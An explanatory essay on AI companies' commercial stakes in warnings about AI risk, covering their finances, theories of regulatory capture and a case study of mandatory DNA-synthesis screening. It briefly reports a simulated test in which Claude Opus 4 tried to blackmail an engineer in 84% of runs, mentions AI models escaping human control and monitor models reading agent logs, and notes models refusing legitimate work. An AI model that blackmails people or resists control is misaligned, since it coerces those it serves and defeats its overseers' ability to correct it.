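# AI Companies' Commercial Interest in Safety Uses of Their Models and in Claims About AI Risk

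## What is in dispute, and who has what at stake

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models warn that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape human control. The same companies propose rules for AI and sell models that customers can use to defend against some of these dangers. Executives, officials and journalists have given opposite answers about whether to believe a company that says its product is dangerous and also sells the protection, partly because they are answering different questions.

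### What the companies sell

An AI vendor develops AI models and sells access to them. The two vendors at the centre of the dispute are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their customers pay by subscription or by usage. The two companies compete mostly over programming and office work, where Anthropic pulled ahead during 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

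Some customers buy the same models for safety-motivated uses, which are uses that reduce a danger. A firm that makes DNA to order can use a model to help check whether a requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous virus, and whether the buyer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it. A software company can use a model to search its code for flaws, so that engineers can fix them before an attacker finds them. A business that lets AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) work on its systems can use another model as a monitor that reads the log of an agent's actions and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

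Vendors make money from each of these uses, as they do from any other sale. Cybersecurity is the awkward case because a model that can find a flaw for the software's owner can also find it for an attacker, so a better model increases both the danger and the value of the defence. Vendors also openly want this market. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI is preparing models customised for cybersecurity. According to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, when OpenAI's sales fell short in late 2026, a company spokesperson pointed to cybersecurity as a new opportunity.

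### The accusations

A risk claim is a public statement about how likely or how severe a harm from AI is. Critics make four separate accusations against vendors whose risk claims are alarming:

- Talk of danger advertises capability. A model that could threaten humanity sounds like a model worth paying for, and a writer in The New Republic added that such talk lets executives pose as the only people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it.
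- Talk of catastrophe distracts from ordinary harms. The same writer named scams against the elderly, the automation of entry-level jobs and children who never learn to read or think for themselves.
- Warnings win rules that exclude rivals. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or of their enforcement to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, levelled it at Anthropic in 2025.
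- Warnings create demand for the vendor's own models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, aimed this one at Anthropic with a remark about a "bomb shelter"; in biology the question arises over a June 2026 letter on DNA screening.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, makes a variant of the capture accusation. He thinks the vendors want protection from existing laws more than a barrier to competitors. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have."

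The opposite accusation is that companies play down risk to sell their products. The New Republic's writer, who covers climate, compared them to oil and gas producers, which first backed efforts to play down the importance of global warming. Once governments seemed to take the problem seriously, those producers published transition plans and kept lobbying against laws they disliked. On this account, an industry can move from denial to concern without changing its goals. The writer granted that the parallel is loose, since Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have been among the most vocal about the dangers, and Amodei may well believe what he says.

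In its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These disclosures are weak evidence on whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere or, as critics allege, advertising. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed in advance.

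In a more specific disclosure, Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident, even one involving another company's model, could damage its business by causing public backlash and stricter regulation. If that is right, fear of AI may help a vendor sell a defensive product this year but also leave it less free to release its next model.

### The money

A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from judging a question one way. They can have one without being dishonest or even aware of it. By late 2026, so much money was at stake that almost every prominent participant in this debate had some conflict of interest.

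Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 and raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies, which made this the largest stock market debut in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Reports of the company's value at that price differ because some count only existing shares, which gives about $1.1 trillion. Adding the shares that employees and others may still receive brings the figure to about $1.5 trillion, as The Tech Portal explained in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price then fell as low as $73.85 before climbing to $122.18 on 3 December. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's market value at that price at roughly $1.63 trillion,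 which counts only existing shares. Including the potential shares would give about $2.2 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over the first nine months, The Tech Portal reported. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

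OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures are rougher. Its annualised revenue stood at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, Hindustan Times reported. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Annualised revenue is a projection, typically made by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate it differently, so comparing their figures requires knowing the method behind each. A count that included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, meant to make comparison with Anthropic easier, had produced $68 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). None of these headline figures separates safety-motivated uses from the rest, so they show the size of the whole business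 but very little about how much a warning about AI risk might add to it.

Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force the company to sound more or less worried about AI risk. The founders can change how it talks about risk, and they have more money at stake in the result than anyone else in the company.

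Whether Anthropic gains from a warning about AI risk depends on the response. It earns money if companies buy more scanning and monitoring, but if a government halts the training of new models, Anthropic would be left with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts and less to sell. Amodei has nonetheless called for the industry to slow down, as Hong noted. That call is hard to explain as a way of selling more Claude, though it is not pure self-sacrifice either, because a slowdown that bound every company would hurt Anthropic less than one it undertook alone, and might suit whichever company was ahead when it began.

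### Those who gain from calm

Chip sellers have the plainest interest on the other side. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in late 2026, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres, so anything that slows the building of data centres costs it money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS in September that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and said of the people who predict catastrophe that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Earlier in the year he had called the intentions of companies that ask for regulation "deeply conflicted". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* called his view unsurprising from a man whose hardware powers the industry. Nvidia, which makes advanced chips, has also fought with Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on their export to China.

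Huang does accept that concerns about safety are legitimate, and he wants companies to assign engineers to the problem and be held responsible for harm under existing law. Nvidia also has commercial interests on both sides. It bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, as did Google, Microsoft and its competitor AMD, and OpenAI is one of its major customers. If fear of hackers persuades banks to run more AI models, Nvidia can sell more chips.

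Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. After the download, the developer cannot vet the user or withdraw the model, so a rule requiring either would burden developers of open-weight models most. These developers therefore gain when officials judge the danger to be small, while vendors of closed models gain when officials judge open-weight models to be especially dangerous. In a heated article for Blaze Media, the software engineer Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and that it casts suspicion on open-weight models because they threaten that business.

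Wilcox may be right about the incentive, but his column doesn't estimate how dangerous open-weight models are, and one of his examples weakens his argument. To show that Anthropic has no standing to lecture others, he cites an extreme simulated test in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. The result is embarrassing for Anthropic, but to the extent that a simulation is good evidence, it is also a reason to take warnings about such models more seriously.

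Investors want growth, and public alarm about AI risk can help or hurt it. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reported, and Google also sells competing models. Agreements made before the listing stop most existing holders from selling all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to a year. During that time, they have a reason to care how public statements about AI risk affect the share price.

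### Motive, influence and truth

The dispute mixes three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether a company has a motive to say something, whether that motive changed what it said, and whether what it said is true.

Accounts, contracts and the wording of a proposed rule can show whether someone making a claim about AI risk has a commercial motive. The figures above suggest that they usually will, so finding a motive does little to settle whether the claim is true. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Huang puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. The estimates cover different periods, but a reader who rejected every estimate from a person with money at stake would have to reject both, and would know no more about the danger than before.

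Influence is much harder to show. Comparing what people said before and after they had a commercial interest helps, as does looking for statements that hurt the speaker's own interests. According to WGCU, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They released Claude two years later, so they did not invent the worry to sell an existing product. This is weak evidence about whether a trillion-dollar company now words its warnings, or chooses which dangers to stress, with customers in mind.

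Whether a risk claim is true does not depend on who makes it or what they stand to gain. Researchers can test the claim that AI helps people make biological weapons by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. They can give one group a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same laboratory work, and compare the results. An evaluator outside the company that makes the model can run such a test.

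Whether a company has a commercial motive for citing safety is a separate question from whether that motive shaped its decision or whether the safety concern is real. Altman's explanation for keeping OpenAI off the stock market is a small example. In September 2026 he said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns, as Business Today reported. A possible commercial motive emerged the next month, when OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be about $20 billion lower than investors had been led to believe. That would have been uncomfortable to disclose in a prospectus. But no public evidence shows that it shaped the decision, and sales were accelerating at the time. There is also good evidence that the safety problem was real, because OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding that it did not meet the company's safety standards.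 Nobody outside the company can say whether Altman would have delayed the listing for that reason alone.

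## Ways a warning or a rule can earn an AI company money

The idea that fear is good for AI companies is too vague to check. It becomes checkable when someone follows the money from one particular warning or rule to a sale or a saving. That takes five steps:

1. Name the warning or the rule, and read its actual wording. A duty to screen orders and a duty to screen orders with AI create different markets.
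2. Name the task it makes necessary, leaving out anything that customers already did.
3. List who can do that task. Besides the vendor there may be rival vendors, ordinary software, human staff and open-weight models.
4. Find out who pays.
5. Work out what the vendor keeps after rivals have taken their share, after the cost of computing, and after any business that the same warning or rule costs it elsewhere.

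A rule can also create a new market in which AI companies are the customers rather than the vendors. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a scheme in which AI companies must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators.

The same steps work for a company that plays risk down, except that it gains by avoiding the cost of a rule. This may be the more common case. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they call mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to contentious readings of existing law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake, all of which are usually arguments for fewer rules. The count comes from news coverage, so it does not measure how much capture takes place.

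An AI company that warns about a risk or calls for a rule can gain in five ways. The warning or rule may create demand for work that AI models can do. Describing a model as dangerous may advertise how capable it is. Complying with a rule may cost competitors more than it costs the company, or the rule may place the duty on another industry. A reputation for caution may also win the company contracts.

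### Demand for work that a model can do

The most direct gain comes when a rule obliges somebody to do a task and the vendor's model is a good way to do it. Four numbers give its size:

*yearly revenue = number of cases × share needing a model × model spending per case × vendor's market share*

The number of cases is how many orders, software changes or agent sessions the rule covers in a year. Industry statistics often give a rough figure. The share needing a model is the fraction of those cases that go to a paid model because of the rule, when ordinary software or a human check would not be enough. Model spending per case depends on how much text the model reads and writes, and an outsider can estimate it from published prices and a trial run. The vendor's market share is its share of spending on this one task, which may be quite different from its share of the whole AI market.

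The share of checks that need an AI model is usually unknown. A rule can require a check without specifying the tool, and customers have little reason to publish which cases they pass to a model. A vendor's share of the business from a narrow use is also hard to find, because headline revenue figures do not show it.

The revenue an AI company could earn from a rule varies widely, as two invented examples show. If a rule makes companies check two million software changes a year, a quarter of them need a model, each of those checks costs $2, and one vendor has 30% of the market, that vendor's revenue is $300,000 a year. Anthropic takes in that much in under three minutes at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. A critic could accurately describe this way of making money, but it is far too small to explain the conduct of a company that size. If a rule instead makes businesses use a second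 model to monitor 100 billion agent sessions a year, at two cents each, and the vendor has 40% of that market, its revenue is $800 million. That is a little over 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the same rate, and a company might well lobby for it. In both cases the vendor keeps less than these amounts, because it has to pay for the computing.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, listed four things that an industry may want from the state: a direct subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, help with substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. In his example, butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement that people buy alongside butter. Compulsory screening or monitoring is likewise a complement to an AI vendor's product.

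Stigler also explained why rivals may end up sharing such a gain. An industry with political power rarely asks for cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers and is split among more and more companies. A general duty to screen or monitor has the same weakness for the vendor, since any competitor can serve the new demand, including the maker of a free open-weight model. A vendor that wanted the money for itself would therefore push for something narrower, such as a list of approved suppliers, a certificate that few companies hold, or a performance level that only the largest models reach. Such wording in a vendor's proposal would be good evidence that it is trying to profit from the rule in this way. The accusation is much weaker if the vendor supports wording that leaves the choice of tool open, or if cheap software already satisfies the rule.

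A broader test is to compare a company's attention to dangers that more use of AI can reduce with its attention to dangers that only less use can reduce. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, from 2022 to 2025. Coverage of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats grew, but the documents had little on addiction or deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising). One remedy for both is to encourage people to use AI less, and the researchers see no economic incentive for vendors to do that.

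The pattern fits a commercial explanation, but academic research shows a similar gap, even though most academics do not sell access to models. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They suspect that industry steers academic research too, but they also suggest other causes, such as the difficulty of measuring deskilling, and they say that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. The result is a reason to examine what vendors leave out of their warnings, but it is weak evidence about why they leave it out.

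A warning can create the same kind of demand without any rule, if customers believe it and buy protection. The vendor is then like a garage that tells a driver what is wrong with the car and offers to fix it. The driver can tell afterwards that the car runs, but not whether it needed all the work. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such services credence goods. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the original argument assumes that the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and that it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair in one place. Under these conditions, sellers tend to prescribe work that is sufficient but not necessary.

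There is evidence that this happens. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations on average than doctors and their relatives. In an experiment in Athens, taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes overtreatment, where the customer gets more than the problem requires, from overcharging, where the customer gets a cheap treatment but is billed for an expensive one. An AI vendor would be overtreating a bank if it persuaded the bank to use the vendor's most expensive model to read every log when a small model, or a sample of the logs, would be enough.

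Part of the theory does not fit AI vendors, because their customers can often test the remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence-goods problem. When a model reports a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can reproduce the flaw and confirm that the fix closes it. A DNA company can run a screening tool on sequences it knows to be dangerous or harmless and count the mistakes. Neither can easily find out how many attackers are trying. After a year without incidents, the buyer doesn't know whether the protection worked or nobody attacked. The theory therefore gives more reason to doubt a vendor's statements about how likely an attack is than those about how well the product performs.

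Many warnings about AI are public, so a company can read one from Anthropic and buy its protection from OpenAI. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts behave honestly under certain conditions, one of which is that a second diagnosis is expensive enough that the customer stays with the first expert. That condition seems not to hold here, so their result does not automatically carry over to AI. However, a vendor has less to gain from exaggerating a warning that helps its competitors equally.

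Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that the person who prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. The equivalent for AI is an independent evaluator that measures the danger and sells no protection. How the evaluator is paid still matters. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a government that pays inspectors only for catching unsafe companies ends up with poor inspectors. Companies take precautions when they see that an inspector is good, so a good inspector catches few unsafe companies and cannot recover the cost of its tools. Paying inspectors by default, and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found, worked better in the model.

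The Ticino figures suggest checking whether AI vendors follow their own advice. If well-informed people buy less of a remedy than they recommend to others, the recommendation is suspect. A vendor that tells banks to monitor every AI agent should monitor its own agents just as closely and pay for the computing. If it does, the advice is probably sincere, though it may still be wrong.

### Danger as a sign of capability

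A company that says its model could hack into a power station also implies that the model is very good with software. Buyers may conclude that it would do well at ordinary programming, and investors that the company is ahead of its competitors. The company can gain this way without a new rule or a protective product, so people can easily allege such a gain but would have trouble measuring it.

If the warnings work as advertising, orders should rise after a warning that contains no other news, and sales staff should be citing the danger in their pitches. A vendor should also publicise the frightening abilities of a model it is about to sell and say less about one it has withdrawn. But when a vendor publishes a model's safety tests together with its performance scores, nobody can tell which of them impressed the customer. The stock market isn't much help yet either. Anthropic's shares had traded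 for only two weeks by 3 December 2026, and their price had swung too widely to show the effect of a single statement.

Buyers can also judge a model's capability by trying it on their own work before paying much for it, and a frightening statement adds little to a good trial. The explanation that warnings are advertising is more plausible for investors, who are betting on models that do not exist yet and cannot try them. It fits poorly when the warning comes with a real loss of business, because a model that never goes on sale, such as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, earns nothing, however capable it sounds.

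### Costs that fall harder on rivals

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control who can enter it. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A rule that makes entry expensive can have a similar effect, even if the government doesn't refuse anyone a licence.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when such a rule is profitable. Raising competitors' costs can bring a profit at once, even if they stay in the market, because a rival with higher costs sells less or charges more. By contrast, a company that cuts its prices to ruin competitors loses money now in the hope of earning it back later. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading company.

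Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. The rule pays for the dominant company if, at its existing level of sales, it raises the price that the company can charge by more than it raises the company's own average cost. When the rule leaves demand unchanged, the price rise for a small increase in costs works out as follows:

*price rise = rivals' added cost per unit ÷ [1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' supply elasticity × rivals' market share)]*

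An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose a rule raises rivals' cost of supplying one more unit by $1. If the demand elasticity is 1, the supply elasticity is 2 and the rivals have half the market, the price rises by 50 cents, and the dominant company gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than 50 cents. If customers would stop buying at a higher price, the price cannot rise and the company gains nothing.

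This fits AI only in part. Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is likely to be fixed, since testing a model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use it. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the leader mainly by driving small rivals out or keeping them from entering. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which is a reason to apply it to AI with care. AI also has no single dominant company. Anthropic's main competitors include OpenAI and Google, which can afford the same tests, so a rule that removed every start-up would leave its strongest competitors in place.

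The design of a rule can show whom it is meant to burden. In the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations and 14,000 if it served only one. Both kinds of truck do the same damage to the road, but only the truck running between stations competes with the train. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long and trucks threatened the railways less, and where more roads had a high-quality surface. Private interests had shaped the limits, and road conditions seem to have mattered too, although Stigler warned that states with more use for trucks may have built better roads.

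For AI, the comparable question is whether a proposed rule gets stricter as models get more dangerous, or as their makers become more of a threat to the companies backing the rule. Another sign is a standard that copies its sponsor's existing practice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies promote their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most new laws aimed at AI, describes a tendency without counting cases. Such a resemblance proves little by itself, since a company may have adopted the practice because it works.

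Exemptions for small developers count against the accusation that AI companies support rules in order to exclude newcomers. A company that accepts such an exemption gives up much of what it would gain from excluding them. Stigler found that politics often favours small companies. Under the original US oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

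### Duties that land on another industry

To prevent people from using an AI model and mail-order DNA to cause harm, a legislature can place a legal duty on the model's developer, the DNA seller, or both. If the duty falls only on the seller, the developer avoids the cost of precautions, may avoid paying damages, and can keep selling a model it would otherwise have to restrict. Someone looking only for new sales would miss these benefits. The developer may also earn money by selling models to the DNA sellers that now have the duty.

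Shifting the duty can also leave the public less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company develops a general-purpose AI system, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can make the system less safe than no standard at all. For example, the developer could do less safety work because it expects the specialists to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both lead to higher safety and performance than no regulation or rules for only one side. The result is theoretical and depends on how strict the standard is, so it does not show that every rule for another industry is harmful.

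The best evidence of a vendor's motives is its position on its own duties. If it campaigns for obligations on DNA sellers or banks while opposing comparable obligations on AI developers, or asks for immunity from lawsuits, it is probably trying to shift the cost to others. Jensen Huang made this sort of accusation when he complained that vendors want relief from existing law. The accusation is much harder to make against a vendor that also accepts duties of its own. There can also be a good practical reason to regulate the other industry. A DNA seller can refuse to ship the physical material no matter which AI model the customer used, if any.

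### A reputation for caution

Hospitals, banks and government departments have reason to avoid suppliers that might embarrass them, so a vendor known for caution may win their contracts even if its model is slightly worse or more expensive. Chalkidis and Søgaard count trust among companies' economic reasons for working on safety, since people prefer products they can rely on and feel comfortable using.

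Purchasing records would show whether a reputation for caution wins customers. Useful evidence would include tenders that award points for safety, buyers that chose a more cautious vendor over a cheaper or more capable one, and contracts that ended after an accident. Any estimate of the gain would have to subtract the customers that caution drives away, such as those whose legitimate work the model refuses or whose intended use the vendor forbids. If buyers decide almost entirely on price and performance, the reputation earns the company little.

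Unlike a frightening announcement, a reputation for caution can be expensive to maintain, because one bad incident may destroy it. Insofar as buyers can check a company's conduct, the company has a financial incentive to take real precautions. A competitor's accident can still hurt a careful company, as Anthropic warned its investors. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to want rules that bind careless competitors, and the public may well want the same rules.

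### When a profitable rule is also a good one

Stigler wrote that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A critical appreciation in ProMarket, published fifty years after his article, calls this sentence the prime example of Stigler overclaiming. Stigler did acknowledge that some industries faced burdensome rules they had not sought, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he treated these as exceptions.

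*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) leaves more room for sincerity. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when they address a widely shared public concern.

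R Street, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves AI vendors as the bootleggers. The comparison works reasonably well for a rule that would take open-weight models off the market. It works less well for screening or monitoring, where the vendor would earn money from people obeying the rule, while a bootlegger earns money from people evading the law. The Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's story are also separate groups, whereas a vendor's founders can believe in the danger and own shares in the company that profits from the response. The story explains who supports a Sunday closing law but has no bearing on whether alcohol is harmful.

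Some rules in medicine and banking give large companies an advantage and may still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views are the subject of Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), pointed to the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large, established firms can afford those trials far more easily than small innovators can. Big drug companies therefore have a commercial reason to defend the requirement, but it also helps protect patients from untested drugs that could poison them. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to close or sell.

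## Would mandatory screening of DNA orders create demand for language models?

In synthesis screening, a seller of synthetic DNA or RNA checks the order and the customer before shipping. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI vendors asked the US Congress to make this screening mandatory, and warned in the same letter that AI might make biological weapons easier to obtain. Language models can do part of the checking, so the vendors were asking for a rule that their own products could help DNA and RNA sellers follow. Enough prices and costs are public to estimate how much the vendors would earn from the rule.

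### The letter and the bill

The letter came out late on the evening of 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that two think tanks organised it, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

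FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check orders for "sequences of concern" (genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins), verify that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators can trace orders later. The signatories point out that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. But they call the evidence about today's threat "genuinely mixed" and add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That wording is surprisingly mild if the vendors who agreed to it meant the letter to frighten people into buying something.

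Some of the other signatories have a more obvious commercial interest than the AI vendors. Executives of the DNA sellers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and Ribbon Bio signed. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Ansa's chief executive, Gammack, explains that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. A mandate would remove that advantage. The founders of Aclid, safely.bio and TwentyTwo, which work on screening tools, also signed, and a mandate would bring their companies customers.

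People without a vendor's motive evidently reached the same conclusion. Several academics with no apparent stake in AI sales signed the letter, including David Relman, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. Tom Inglesby also signed, and his Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) had praised the main Senate bill in February, four months before the letter.

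That bill is S.3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. OpenAI has publicly supported it, according to a newsletter from NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the detailed rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, DNA sellers would have to screen orders, verify customers' identity and submit to audits, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company. PolicyRisk also notes that the duties would cover companies that make or sell DNA-printing machines, and that anyone who receives federal money could buy only from sellers that comply. A seller could meet all of these duties without a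 language model.

Congress has not passed the bill. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such a law, urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

The White House moved first, issuing a policy on 5 November that covers researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, they may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has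 verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so the new demand from a law would come mostly from them, and only from those whose suppliers do not already screen everyone.

### Why checking the customer costs more than checking the DNA

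Screening has two parts. The first, sequence screening, compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous ones. This is mostly done by specialised software, some of which is free. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes one free system, SecureDNA, as fast and private, with almost no false alarms. A general language model would add little to this step.

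Customer verification means finding out who the buyer is and whether the purchase is legitimate. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) compared four sets of guidance in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* and found that they broadly agreed. A seller should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, also establish that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. This can mean reading publications, grants, permits and company records. Many customers write only "research purposes" when asked what they want the DNA for. Even a detailed answer can be hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another.

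Customer verification costs much more than sequence screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) gives British estimates of £0.10 per gene-length order for screening and £0.95 for verification. For an order that the software has flagged, the estimates are £0.53 and £73. Most of the money pays for people's time.

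DNA sellers have been trying to save money on screening since long before language models could help. *Nature* described a "standards war" in 2009, when two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected list, which they would keep updating, without any human analysis. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and its backers dropped it within months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. If mandatory screening creates demand for language models, it will probably be for the laborious work of checking customers.

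### Who would receive the "demand signal"

In January 2026, two staff members of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a paper in favour of mandatory screening. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) openly count new demand among the benefits of a mandate. They write that it would create a "demand signal" for companies that sell screening, and they name Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN as established ones. Several researchers told them that they wanted to start businesses based on new screening methods, often built on recent AI, but that uncertainty about future rules made it hard to raise money.

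The companies in question are specialists, although a critic could quote this as an admission that safety rules are good for AI companies in general. The specialists' new methods are meant to make screening cheaper and harder to defeat, which does not necessarily involve buying anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a specialist does use a general language model, the model's vendor receives a small part of what the DNA seller pays the specialist.

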